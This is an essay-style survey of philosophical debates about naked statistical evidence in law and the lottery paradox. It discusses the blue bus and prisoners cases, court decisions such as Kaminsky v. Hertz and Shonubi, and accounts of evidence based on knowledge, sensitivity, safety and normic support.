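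Market shares are still relevant. If the witness says "blue" and the court learns that Blue Bus runs only 25% of the buses, the probability that the bus was blue is (.25 × .7) / (.25 × .7 + .75 × .3), or about .44. A court that ignored the share would find against a company that probably wasn't responsible. The puzzle is therefore whether statistics are sufficient for a verdict, not whether a court should hear them.

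The same thing happens in criminal cases. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, describes a riot in which 100 people walk out of a shop with televisions, only one of which was paid for. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of them. It is 99% likely that he stole it, but convicting him on that basis would seriously wrong him. Now suppose a witness says he saw Joe steal a television, and the police later find it in Joe's home. The witness could be lying and somebody could have planted the television. Most of us would put the chance of something like that above 1%, but we would still be more willing to convict Joe than in the first case.

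Smith then extends the argument beyond the courtroom. If he told Joe's family, friends and employer that Joe was a thief, with only the numbers to go on, he would wrong Joe in much the same way. He may say that Joe very probably stole the television, but he may not drop the "very probably". The same restriction applies to saying that a lottery ticket will lose, but here somebody's reputation is also at stake.

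Timothy Williamson's theory of evidence could be used to deny that the witness is the riskier source. On this theory, a person's evidence is whatever she knows, so if a truthful witness lets her know that Joe stole the television, that fact is part of her evidence and has probability 1. Smith replies that this can't help a court, because legal rules settle what counts as evidence at a trial. The jury's evidence is that a witness *said* Joe did it, and the probability of guilt given that testimony may well be below .99.

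### Kaminsky v. Hertz

Courts don't always reject statistical evidence. In November 1974, a large sheet of ice fell from the top of a truck on a Michigan highway and smashed the windshield of a passing Volkswagen. Joyce Kaminsky, who was in the car, lost her right eye. Witnesses could identify the truck only by its yellow colour and Hertz logo. Both sides agreed that Hertz owned about 90% of the trucks matching that description. The rest belonged to licensees or franchisees, or were former Hertz trucks whose new owners had kept the logo. The trial judge thought any verdict against Hertz would be guesswork and ended the case.

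The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's decision. Holbrook (1979), in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp*, reasoned that since Hertz owned 90% of such trucks, the preponderance of the evidence could not show that Hertz *didn't* own this one. The court sent the case back so that Hertz could offer evidence that the truck was someone else's and a jury could decide. Some philosophers, including Smith, wrongly report that the court found Hertz liable.

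Holbrook had reasons besides the percentage. He held that a company has a duty to answer for the trucks it puts its name on, and that the logo creates a presumption of ownership. Hertz could try to rebut this presumption from its own records, which the injured couple had no access to. Michigan also required trucks of this kind to display their owner's name, and two people who had driven behind the truck for about two miles had seen no name on it except Hertz.

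*Kaminsky* is a doubtful example of naked statistical evidence. By Thomson's test, the logo is individualized evidence, because Hertz's owning the truck would explain the Hertz logo on it, whereas nothing about the accident would explain why Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses. The 90% figure describes how reliable the logo is, much as 70% describes how reliable the eyewitness is. The case does show that an American court was willing to accept an explicit percentage as part of the proof, but not that the court would have accepted a percentage alone.

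### Moss: legal proof as knowledge

If nobody can know from market shares whose bus it was, perhaps a court has to know that a defendant is liable before it finds against him. Sarah Moss defends the view that legal proof requires knowledge, which could solve both the legal puzzle and the lottery puzzle. On her view, the jury shouldn't say that the prisoner is guilty, and the ticket holder shouldn't say that she has lost, because neither knows it.

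This fits criminal trials better than civil ones. A jury that thinks a company is 60% likely to be at fault can't know that it is at fault, but the civil standard requires the jury to find against it. Moss answers that people can know probabilistic contents, meaning that a degree of confidence can amount to knowledge. A doctor may know that a patient will probably recover, even if she has no opinion about whether he *will* recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the resulting standards. In a civil case, the jurors must be at least .5 confident that the defendant is liable, and this confidence must itself be knowledge. In a criminal case, they must know that the defendant is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply know that he is guilty.

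But the ticket holder could say "It's probably a loser." If she knows that her ticket has probably lost, then jurors who have seen the market shares seem to know that the bus was probably blue, and that would be enough to meet the civil standard.

Moss avoids this result with a moral norm called the rule of consideration. Roughly, when people form beliefs about a person, they should often keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. They have no such duty when they form beliefs about a lottery ticket. Jurors who take seriously the possibility that the defendant is the prisoner who hid in the shed have no evidence that rules it out, so they don't know that he is guilty, or even that he probably is.

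Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that we should reject Moss's account because it depends on this rule. Even someone who likes the rule might wonder how well it fits the blue bus case. Treating a man as guilty because of the group he was in seems disrespectful to him, but it is less clear that a bus company can complain of being stereotyped. The rule also makes the two puzzles less alike than they first seemed, since the juror's situation differs from the ticket holder's morally but not in the odds.

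Günther (2025) argues in *Probability of Guilt* that a court should find a defendant guilty if and only if it is rational for the court to believe that he is guilty. He draws on Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, on which, roughly, it is rational to believe something only if its probability would stay above one half no matter what you learned, as long as it was consistent with the belief. In the prison yard case, you could learn that the innocent man is either this prisoner or the one next to him. That is consistent with this prisoner's guilt, but it would lower the probability that he is guilty from .99 to .5, so you shouldn't believe that he is guilty.

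The blue bus case is less straightforward on this approach, because the verdict seems to depend on how finely the court divides up the possibilities. If the court distinguishes only two, "a blue bus did it" and "a red bus did it", then learning something consistent with the first would never lower its probability below .75. But if there are 75 blue buses and 25 red ones, and the court treats each bus as a separate possibility, then learning that the culprit was either blue bus number 1 or one of the red buses would lower the probability that it was blue to 1/26.

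Theories that require knowledge or rational belief lead to more mistaken verdicts overall. Letting all hundred prisoners go means 99 false acquittals to prevent one false conviction, which is far beyond ten to one. Enoch and colleagues therefore asked why courts should care about knowledge if doing so makes them less accurate. According to Ross, Clayton Littlejohn answers that blaming someone is reasonable only on evidence that can provide knowledge. This answer has force in the prisoners' case, because convicting someone of murder blames him. It is weaker in the bus company's case, since a civil court may only be deciding who should pay.

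### Incentives

In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher distinguish why we are suspicious of statistics from whether we should be. They explain the suspicion by the fact that a belief based on statistics is not sensitive, meaning that one would have held it even if it had been false. But they deny that sensitivity matters to the law in itself, and instead justify the suspicion by the effect that verdicts have on how people behave. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later defence of the same position, insists on this denial and objects that Moss's description of the position as an "epistemic" theory is misleading.

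Suppose you are one of the hundred prisoners, and 98 of the others are about to attack the guard. If courts convict on statistics alone, they will convict you whether or not you join in, so the threat of punishment gives you no reason to stay out of it. If they instead rely on a witness who is right 70% of the time about who took part, joining the attack raises your chance of conviction from .3 to .7. A penalty can deter people only to the extent that breaking the law makes them more likely to suffer it. By this measure the witness is much more useful than the statistic, even though verdicts based on the statistic would be right more often.

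Courts that refuse statistical evidence may get more verdicts wrong in the cases they hear, but if they deter more crime, there will be fewer cases and fewer victims. We should weigh these benefits against the extra wrong verdicts. Which is greater depends on the facts and may vary with the kind of wrongdoing. Enoch and Fisher accept this, and propose that whether a court admits statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence.

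The blue bus case gives this theory some support. If courts always assigned liability by market share, then out of every 100 accidents involving an unidentified bus, Blue Bus would cause 75 and pay for 100, while its smaller competitor would cause 25 and pay for none. The competitor would have no financial reason to drive carefully when its buses were unlikely to be identified. But a rule against statistical evidence is hardly better, because then neither company pays for these accidents. The market-share argument also does not obviously apply to gatecrashers or prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the deterrence argument has to explain those cases by itself.

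Incentives also don't explain why a ticket holder shouldn't say that her ticket has lost, since saying so doesn't affect the draw. On this view, people may be suspicious in both cases for the same reason, but they have a good reason to act on the suspicion only in the legal case.

### Doubts about a single statistical model

Katie Steele and Mark Colyvan instead trace the suspicion to uncertainty about the statistical model. With naked statistical evidence, practically the whole probability comes from a single model, and we may be unsure whether that model is right. The figure of .75 for the blue bus rests on the assumption that a blue bus is as likely as any other bus to cause an accident at that time and place. If Blue Bus trains its drivers better, or doesn't run buses at night, the figure is wrong.

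A real sentencing dispute shows how much can depend on such assumptions. In December 1991 customs officers at JFK Airport found that Charles Shonubi had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips between Nigeria and the United States, which the prosecution wanted the judge to take into account. Its expert had data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the airport. He repeatedly drew seven amounts from these data to simulate 100,000 series of trips, and concluded with a probability of .99 that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams in total on the earlier trips.

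Another expert objected that smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, and that those who carry more may be easier to catch. The data would then come mostly from experienced smugglers and overstate what Shonubi carried on his first trips. The judge replied that beginners practise by swallowing grapes, so they may learn quickly. Nobody could settle the matter, because the data didn't include how many trips each smuggler had made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case as an example of model uncertainty, following Colyvan and Helen Regan, who see the reference class problem (Venn's worry about which group to count) as one form of it. The .99 was a probability *given the model* and did not allow for the chance that the model was wrong.

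A court could allow for the possibility that a statistical model is unsound. Suppose the court is 90% sure that the model is sound, the model gives a probability of .99, and the court would consider the odds even if the model were unsound. The overall probability is then .9 × .99 + .1 × .5, or about .94, which is still above the .9 threshold. So if model uncertainty explains why courts should refuse to rely on statistics alone, it can't do so merely by lowering the probability. The standard of proof would also have to require that the probability not depend too heavily on one questionable model.

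Requiring this makes some sense when a court has many cases to decide. Mistakes that come from bad luck tend to fall on different parties, but a faulty model produces mistakes in the same direction every time. If Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses but causes only 40% of the accidents, a court that goes by market share will wrongly hold Blue Bus liable in 60 of every 100 cases.

David Kaye and Dale Nance have made the related suggestion that thin evidence is itself suspicious. If a claimant offers only market shares, the court may wonder why she has nothing better, and should perhaps lower the probability it gives her claim. This is plausible in the bus case, because other people may have seen the bus. It doesn't help with the prisoners, where no better evidence exists and nobody is at fault for its absence.

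The prisoners are also the hardest case for [Steele and Colyvan's](#) explanation.

The model for the imaginary prisoners consists of counting to 99, and the model of a fair lottery is about as secure as a model can be, yet people are reluctant to rely on either. Our reaction to the prisoners may be a habit learned from real cases, where courts are never this sure of their figures, but that doesn't explain our reaction to the lottery.

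### The case for accepting statistics

Some writers think the common reaction is a mistake. Shaviro argues that if the parties to a civil case matter equally, justice seems to favour the pedestrian, because a verdict for her minimises the risk of an unjust decision. Others add that witnesses are often unreliable and easily influenced, so preferring them to good statistics may be just a bias.

Ross gives a more specific argument, which starts with victims. A rule that statistics are never enough protects defendants who did nothing wrong, but it also guarantees that some injured people can never recover anything. He gives two examples from real litigation:

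- **Asbestos.** Many British labourers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, had worked for several employers who negligently exposed them to it. A popular theory at the time held that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could show whose fibre it was. In a series of cases that began with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the courts allowed a worker to recover in full from any employer who had materially increased his risk.
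- **DES.** Several American companies negligently sold this drug to pregnant women, and it caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later the daughters couldn't find out who had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market.

The asbestos cases are better examples than *Kaminsky* of courts relying on statistics to decide who should pay. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret them, but Ross thinks the decisions were right whichever interpretation is correct. If the courts had refused to rely on statistics, employers would have had less reason to protect their workers, so incentives can be an argument for relying on statistics as well as against it.

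All the drug companies in these cases had been negligent, but only one bus company had, so dividing the damages in the blue bus case would make an innocent company pay. Ross replies that if the bus companies have similar safety standards, their market shares roughly reflect how much risk each one imposes on pedestrians. A company with better standards could prove it and pay less. Bus companies can also fit their vehicles with trackers, and he thinks a company that chooses not to can fairly bear some of the cost when nobody can tell whose bus it was.

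He also calculates how dividing the damages would affect the parties. Suppose Blue Bus runs 65% of the buses and Red Bus 35%, and the damages are £100,000. If the court dismisses the case, the pedestrian goes without £100,000 that somebody owes her. If it divides the damages in those proportions, she gets the full amount and the innocent company wrongly pays either £35,000 or £65,000, which is a smaller injustice in either case than leaving her with nothing.

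On average, though, dividing the damages takes more money from innocent companies than making Blue Bus pay everything. Blue Bus is innocent 35% of the time, so making it pay everything would take an average of £35,000 per case from an innocent company. Dividing the damages takes .65 × £35,000 + .35 × £65,000, or £45,500. But over 100 such accidents, division makes each company pay for about as many as it caused, whereas the other policy makes Blue Bus pay for all of them. So people who agree about every probability can reasonably prefer different rules, depending on whether they care most about mistakes in individual cases or the overall burden on each company.

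Ross doesn't think courts should always accept statistics. He compares the blue bus with a "monopoly bus", on a route where only one company runs a regular service and one bus in 10,000 belongs to a private owner. The case for making the company pay seems much stronger there, although the evidence is of the same kind. He concludes that the odds matter by degrees, and that it also matters who would suffer from a mistake and who could have prevented the gap in the evidence. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021) he had already argued that legal systems have tasks of their own, and that we can't settle how they should treat evidence by asking what an individual ought to believe.

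A court that divides damages by market share also never has to declare that a blue bus hit the pedestrian. It can say that this is 65% likely and order payment in proportion, much as a ticket holder can leave the prize out of her budget without saying that she has lost. This approach doesn't work for the prisoners, because a court that gave all hundred of them 99% of a sentence would knowingly punish one who had done nothing.

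## Counterfactual explanations: sensitivity and safety

Longer odds don't help the ticket holder, and a larger market share doesn't seem to help the pedestrian, so several philosophers have looked for the fault in something other than probability. They apply two counterfactual tests to a person's belief. The sensitivity test is whether she would still have believed the claim if it had been false, and the safety test is whether her belief could easily have been false.

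### Sensitivity

A person's belief that *p* is sensitive if she would not have believed *p* had *p* been false. In symbols:

¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*)

Here ¬ means "not", B(*p*) means that she believes *p*, and *X* □→ *Y* means "if *X* were true, *Y* would be true". Philosophers usually evaluate these conditionals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Her belief is sensitive if she doesn't believe *p* in the worlds most like ours where *p* is false.

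Enoch and colleagues apply this to two lotteries. In the first, you know only that your ticket had a one in a million chance of winning. In the second, your ticket had a one in a thousand chance, but you have read the winning numbers in the newspaper and yours aren't there. If the newspaper would miss a win of yours one time in a thousand, the chance that you have won is about 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, again one in a million. Yet most people think you know that you have lost in the second lottery but not in the first. If you had won the first, you would still have believed that you had lost, because the odds would have been the same, whereas if you had won the second, the newspaper would very probably have printed your numbers.

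The word "probably" matters here because the newspaper might have made a mistake. Enoch and colleagues therefore call a belief sensitive if the person would *most probably* not have held it had it been false. Without this qualification, whether your belief is sensitive would depend heavily on which worlds are most like ours. A world in which you won and the newspaper got it wrong is unlikely, but it may closely resemble ours, since the page in front of you would look the same.

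The blue bus case works in the same way. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, Blue Bus would still have run 75% of the buses, and a court that relied on this figure would still have found against the company. An eyewitness who is right 70% of the time would probably have said something else. A chance of .7 is low for "most probably", but there is no chance that the market share would have been different.

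Sensitivity also handles a case that is awkward for Thomson's causal test. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, imagine a stadium where nobody bought a ticket. This statistic seems good enough to convict any one spectator of gatecrashing, even though it has no causal connection with his doing so. Thomson has to make an exception for such cases. Sensitivity requires no exception, because if the spectator had paid, the statistic would have been false.

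### DeRose on why we deny knowledge

Dretske and Nozick made sensitivity a requirement for knowledge, which is why they had to give up closure. Saul Kripke gave a notorious example of this. Suppose a district is full of fake barns, but none of the fakes is red because red paint won't stick to them. You look at a real barn, which is red. If there had been no red barn there, you wouldn't have believed there was one. But if there had been no barn there, there might have been a white fake, and you would have taken it for a barn. So your belief that it's a red barn is sensitive, while your belief that it's a barn is not, and you could know the first without being able to know the second. Melchior (2021) lists such failures of closure among the main problems for sensitivity.

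DeRose avoids this by explaining only our judgments about knowledge. On his "subjunctive conditionals account", we tend to judge that someone doesn't know a claim when we think her belief is insensitive, meaning that she would have held it even if it had been false. He takes no position on whether she does know. He can therefore explain why people say that they can't repay a debt this year but won't say that their lottery ticket has lost, without having to hold that they know the first and not the second.

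He also compares his account with Gilbert Harman's older one, on which the basketball fan knows the result because the Bulls' victory best explains what the newspaper printed. DeRose points out that the fan can also say that her neighbour's copy reports a Bulls win, although the neighbour's copy doesn't explain what is in hers. His own account covers this case. If the neighbour's copy had reported something else, that would probably be because the Bulls lost, and then her copy would have been different too.

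Ernest Sosa's rubbish chute example is harder to deal with. You drop a bag down the chute of your apartment building and believe that it will soon be in the basement. You would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way, so your belief is insensitive. But nearly everyone agrees that you know where the bag will be. This counts against DeRose as well as Nozick, because we easily judge that you know, even though insensitivity is supposed to block that judgment. DeRose says only that we *tend* to deny knowledge in such cases, so one exception doesn't refute him, but he would need to explain why the tendency disappears here.

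There are also sensitive beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge. In an example from *Solving the Lottery Problem* (Zhao 2026), Kattie buys a ticket from a machine that pays winners on the spot but makes losers wait for an announcement. She doesn't know this. No money comes out, and she concludes from the odds alone that she has lost. If she had won, the machine would have paid her and she would have believed that she had won, so her belief is sensitive. Yet she seems no better placed to know than any other ticket holder. The example makes DeRose's explanation of the ordinary case less convincing, because Kattie has the same evidence as an ordinary ticket holder and we judge her in the same way, but insensitivity can't be the reason. It doesn't refute him, since he never said that sensitivity is sufficient for knowledge.

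Nozick's own version of the condition handles Kattie's case by holding fixed the way she forms her belief. We consider worlds in which she wins but still goes by the odds, perhaps because the machine has jammed, and so wrongly believes that she has lost. Zhao replies that this version rules out too much. Cindy believes, from the odds, that she is *unlikely* to win. If somebody had secretly rigged the draw in her favour, she would have looked at the same odds and believed the same thing, so her belief is insensitive too. This is awkward because everybody allows the ticket holder to say "It's probably a loser".

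### Sensitivity in court

Smith gives two main counterexamples to the use of sensitivity for legal evidence. In one, a witness sees a blue bus hit the pedestrian and truthfully says so in court. She also has a private grudge against Blue Bus and would have blamed it whichever bus she had seen, so her testimony is insensitive. But the court does not know about the grudge and does nothing wrong by relying on her.

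The other adds a detail to the case of Joe and the looted televisions. Suppose Joe did steal his television, on the spur of the moment, when he noticed the looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and the evidence against him would not have existed. So the statistics are sensitive to his guilt, but a court still shouldn't convict him on them.

Enoch and colleagues anticipated cases in which a witness is lying or mistaken. They suggested that testimony differs from statistics because it is sensitive in the best cases, even if not in every case. Smith replies that if they mean only that testimony can be sensitive under the right conditions, this doesn't distinguish it from statistics, because statistics can be too, as Joe's case shows. He allows that the idea could be developed better.

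Smith's deeper objection is that a jury couldn't use the test. The evidence may well be sensitive to Joe's guilt if he is one of the 99 thieves, but not if he is the one customer who paid, so the jury would have to decide whether he is guilty before it could decide whether the evidence is sensitive. And if verdicts depended on sensitivity, two courts with the same evidence might have to reach opposite verdicts because of facts that neither could discover. Smith also thinks that sensitivity is the wrong sort of condition, since it was meant to separate knowledge from merely justified belief, and a proper verdict is more like a justified belief in that it can be mistaken.

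In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre reply to Michael Pardo, but their reply also applies to Smith's cases. They use sensitivity only to explain our suspicion of statistics in central cases, and such an explanation can survive counterexamples, just as one healthy smoker doesn't show that smoking is harmless. They justify the law's practice by incentives instead. This defence is reasonable, but Joe's case looks fairly central, because we distrust the evidence against him straight away, without first asking whether he had planned to take a television.

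A more promising repair, which Zhao reports that Günther has proposed, requires the court to believe that the evidence would not have existed had the defendant not been responsible. This gives the right answer in both of Smith's cases. When the court supposes that another company's bus caused the accident, it expects the witness to have said so, because it doesn't know about her grudge. When it supposes that Joe is innocent, he is most likely the customer who paid, and the evidence would be the same. Zhao objects that Amy could meet the condition by trusting a lottery employee who, unknown to her, is guessing when he says that her ticket will win. Even if he happened to be right, she wouldn't know that it will win. This shows that the condition isn't enough for knowledge, but the objection is weaker against Günther's proposal about verdicts, because a court that trusts a plausible witness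 may have acted properly even if the witness was guessing.

### Safety and close possibilities

A belief that *p* is safe if *p* is true in every close possible world in which the person forms the belief in the same way. People often abbreviate this as

B(*p*) □→ *p*

which looks like the sensitivity condition turned round. With ordinary conditionals that would make the two equivalent, as "if it's a dog, it's an animal" is equivalent to "if it isn't an animal, it isn't a dog". Conditionals about what would have happened don't behave in this way. Enoch and Spectre suggest a table that looks red to you under a red light. A white table would have looked the same, so your belief that it's red isn't sensitive. But if a law that you have never heard of forbids putting any other colour of table under such lights, a white table may be a remote enough possibility for your belief to be safe.

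On Duncan Pritchard's account, the ticket holder's belief is unsafe, even though it has only one chance in 20 million of being false, because she wins if "a few coloured balls fall in a slightly different configuration". Nobody's character or plans would have to be different, and no machine would have to break down, so a world in which she wins is very like ours, however improbable it was. Pritchard thinks rather more would have to change for a careful newspaper to misprint the numbers.

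Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety in general depends on which possibilities are close, not on how probable they are. This makes a large difference to closure. Take the earlier example of a hundred independent answers, each with a .99 probability of being right, and suppose that each answer is true in every close world. Then no close world contains a wrong answer, so the conjunction of all hundred is also true in every close world. A person who competently deduces the conjunction can know it, although its probability is only .37.

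Williamson accepts this consequence and thinks that, in extreme cases, people know things that are objectively improbable. An author who knows every claim in her long book could come to know by deduction that it contains no mistakes. Nobody can deduce which ticket has won a lottery in the same way, because each ticket wins in some close world, and so nobody knows the necessary premises, that the other tickets lost. In a later paper, Williamson (2014) discusses a different kind of improbable knowledge, in which someone knows something although it is very improbable, on her own evidence, that she knows it. He suggests that neglecting this possibility may make some sceptical claims and some denials of closure seem more plausible than they are.

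### The threat to inductive knowledge

The rubbish chute is a problem for safety too. The bag could have snagged in the shaft, which seems at least as close a possibility as winning a lottery. If a safe belief must be true in *all* close worlds, you don't know that the bag will reach the basement. If it need only be true in *most*, you do know, but then the ticket holder also knows that she has lost. Zhao credits this dilemma to John Greco (*How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, 2020). Zhao and Baumann think that defenders of safety have underestimated it (*Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, 2020).

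In Hawthorne's example, the woman's true belief that she can't afford a safari isn't safe either. If her ticket wins in a close world, then in that world she can afford the safari but, until she hears the result, believes she can't. Closure holds, but only because she knows neither that her ticket has lost nor that she can't afford to go.

A defender of safety could insist that a snag in the chute is more remote than it looks. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, have an argument that is harder to escape in this way, because it doesn't require anyone to compare particular possibilities. According to quantum mechanics, a marble that you drop has a minute chance of tunnelling straight through the floor. They argue roughly as follows:

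1. Someone who has just dropped a marble can know that it will land on the floor.
2. Whether she knows this doesn't depend on how many other people are dropping marbles.
3. So imagine a world in which so many people have just dropped marbles that at least one marble will very probably tunnel.
4. If something has a high chance of happening, it happens in some close world.
5. So there is a close world in which somebody's marble tunnels while its owner believes that it will land on the floor. Her belief isn't safe, and she doesn't know.
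6. Everyone's position is the same, so nobody knows, which contradicts steps 1 and 2.

Suppose that each marble has a one in a million chance of tunnelling (the real chance is far smaller) and that five million people drop one. The chance that no marble tunnels is then (1 − 1/1,000,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. The argument doesn't assume closure, since nobody deduces anything. Step 4 is only about high chances. If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, surely it could easily break down. This is much harder to deny than the claim that every event with *some* chance of happening happens in a close world, which the argument doesn't assume. That claim would immediately rule out knowledge of a chancy future, and a defender of safety has to reject it anyway.

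### Replies

One reply is to require truth only in most close worlds. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that this encourages the thought that a ticket holder can know she will lose, though they think that may be a welcome result. But two claims can each be true in most close worlds when their conjunction is not, so closure fails even for arguments with two premises. Someone might know that it's raining, and know that if it's raining she should take an umbrella, without being able to know that she should take one. Beliefs that are true by luck can also meet the weaker condition. Suppose a woman expects a dry match to light because matches of that brand always have. Friction wouldn't have lit this one, but a freak burst of radiation does. Her belief was true in most close worlds, since the match lights normally in most of them, but it doesn't seem to have been knowledge.

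Sosa accepts the weaker condition and concludes that the ticket holder does know. He explains the common judgment that she doesn't as a confusion. Her belief is safe but insensitive, and because the two conditionals look so alike, people mistake the failure of one for a failure of the other. Zhao replies that the belief about the rubbish bag is also safe in this sense and insensitive, so people should make the same mistake about it, and they don't. This reply seems right to me only if people picture the two cases in the same way, but Sosa gives no reason to think that they don't.

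Another reply is to judge closeness separately for each person. A world in which a stranger's marble tunnels need not count as close when we ask what you know about yours. This answers the version of the argument with many people, but the argument returns if one person has beliefs about millions of marbles. It would be arbitrary to say that she knows about some of them, and strange to say that she would have known about a few if only she hadn't thought about the rest. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio therefore take seriously the option of judging closeness separately for each *belief*. This would probably mean giving up closure for many premises, because the belief in a conjunction is a new belief with its own set of close worlds. It also doesn't explain the lottery by itself, since we would still need a reason to count a win as close to the belief about the ticket when tunnelling isn't close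 to the belief about the marble.

The remaining option is to deny step 4, which preserves both ordinary knowledge and closure, and seems to fit best with Williamson's view that people can know improbable things. But safety was appealing because of its connection with danger, and it is odd to say that a belief is in no danger of being false when it has a high chance of being false. This option also requires something other than chance to determine which worlds are close.

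Pritchard distinguishes the lottery from the rubbish chute by how much would have to change for the belief to be false. He requires a belief to be true in *all very close* worlds and in *most close* ones. A world where the ticket wins is very close because only the balls need to fall differently. A world where a bag snags in a well-made chute is merely close because, he thinks, many details would have to be different. This is not obviously true. A bag might snag because one corner hung a centimetre further to the left, which seems no greater a change than a ball falling differently.

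Even if Pritchard is right about the chute, a win can be made remote without giving the ticket holder any knowledge. In Zhao's example, Lottie chose number 13, and after she forms her belief that she will lose, a chemical reaction makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the machine's outlet. For her to win, somebody would now have to open the machine, notice the ball and replace it. On Pritchard's account, her belief and those of all the other players who chose 13 have become safe, although none of them has learned anything. In Zhao's later example, the lottery company has run out of money and secretly plans to name an unsold ticket as the winner. Jimmy, who has bought a ticket and knows only the advertised odds, still doesn't know that he will lose. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, uses a lottery whose method of deciding the winner makes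 any other result extremely remote.

Defenders can say that safety is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and that Lottie and Jimmy lack something else. That is consistent, but the ordinary ticket holder presumably lacks the same thing, since she has the same kind of evidence. Its absence could then explain all three cases without appeal to safety. In an earlier paper, Zhao suggests adding a condition about the person's awareness of nearby ways to be wrong. This might separate lotteries from chutes, because people who buy tickets think about winning and people who throw out rubbish rarely think about snags. But even after a colleague has reminded her about misprints, DeRose's fan can say that the Bulls won. To explain that, we would have to say that misprints aren't nearby, which again requires a way to measure closeness.

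Some philosophers doubt that closeness can explain lottery cases. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues against Pritchard that it explains them no better than probability does. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* reports a similar worry from Hawthorne. If closeness isn't defined independently of knowledge, no case can straightforwardly refute the safety condition, which then describes the structure of knowledge but doesn't provide a test for it. If closeness instead means having a non-negligible chance, beliefs about the past become trivially safe and beliefs about the future too risky. Williamson's argument for closure needs only the structure, but an explanation of why the ticket holder doesn't know must also specify which worlds are close.

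Zhao now prefers to set aside other possible worlds and ask why the person actually holds the belief. On this view, called explanationism, a belief is knowledge only if its truth plays a crucial part in explaining why the person holds it. The draw explains the numbers in the newspaper, which explain the reader's belief, but nothing about the draw explains the belief of someone who has only the odds. In the chute case, you believe that bags normally reach the basement. The truth of that belief explains your past experience with the chute and entails that your bag will arrive if circumstances are normal. The odds never entail that a particular ticket has lost.

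This treats Lottie, Jimmy and Kattie alike, as it should. But a woman who has bought a losing ticket every week for ten years could reason as you do about the chute. She believes that her tickets normally lose, which explains her experience and entails that this week's ticket will lose if circumstances are normal. An explanationist who denies that she knows it will lose would have to say why a snag in the chute would be abnormal but a winning ticket would not.

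## Explanations from normality and relevant alternatives

A rubbish bag snagging in its chute and a ticket winning a lottery are both improbable, but only the snag seems to need an explanation. Smith bases a theory of justified belief, and of legal proof, on this difference.

### Normic support

On Smith's definition, evidence E normally supports a claim P if it would take more explanation for E to be true and P false than for both to be true. Suppose you hold ticket 72 in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one guaranteed winner. The odds make it 99% likely that your ticket has lost. If it has won, you may be surprised, but its win needs no more explanation than a win for ticket 45. So the odds don't normally support the claim that your ticket has lost. A newspaper that lists 45 as the winning number does support it, because if 72 had won, the newspaper's mistake would need an explanation.

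The two kinds of evidence about the bus differ in the same way. Even if Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses on the route, a red one could just happen to have hit the pedestrian. But if an eyewitness testified that the bus was blue and it was really red, there must be an explanation. Perhaps she was hallucinating, or lied to smear the company.

"Normal" in this sense doesn't mean "frequent". Ticket 72 wins only one such lottery in a hundred, yet Smith, following Jonathan Vogel, thinks its winning would not be abnormal. An eyewitness who is wrong 30% of the time makes mistakes often, yet each mistake still has some explanation.

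Normic support therefore requires more than high probability, since selling more tickets never supplies it. It doesn't require certainty, because a witness can supply it and still be wrong. Smith proposes that a court should find against a defendant only if the total evidence normically supports the case against him. He doesn't say that this is enough, and he sees a reason to keep a probability threshold as well. Suppose there are ten independent things that could have misled a witness, each with a probability of .07. Any of them would explain a mistake, so her testimony normically supports what she says. But the probability that none of them happened is .93¹⁰, or about .48.

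Smith, in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, connects the theory with the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". Suppose a man tries to leave a shopping centre with unpaid-for goods in his bag. To doubt his guilt, you have to supply a story, such as that somebody planted the goods or that they fell in when he bumped into a shelf. Smith calls this an active doubt. A doubt about whether a particular prisoner joined the attack on the guard is passive because it needs no story, since he could simply be the one who didn't join. On this account, passive doubts are always reasonable, however improbable, while active doubts tend to seem unreasonable when no evidence supports the story.

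Unlike the sensitivity test, this test can be applied by a jury that has not yet decided whether the defendant is guilty. It also gives the right answer in both of the cases that were problems for sensitivity, the witness with a secret grudge and Joe's impulsive theft.

In *Between Probability and Certainty*, Smith compares his theory to the safety condition, with normal worlds taking the place of close ones. Roughly, a claim has normic support if it is true in all the most normal worlds in which the evidence is true. If a hundred claims each pass this test, so does their conjunction, which lets Smith keep multi-premise closure. He must then accept that justified belief can extend to very improbable conjunctions, as Williamson accepts for knowledge.

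Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, objects that this definition counts irrelevant evidence as support. Grass is green in practically all normal worlds, including those where polar bears have elongated hind paws. So evidence that polar bears have elongated hind paws would normically support the claim that grass is green. Gardiner suggests we could keep normality without the possible worlds, but closure would then need another defence.

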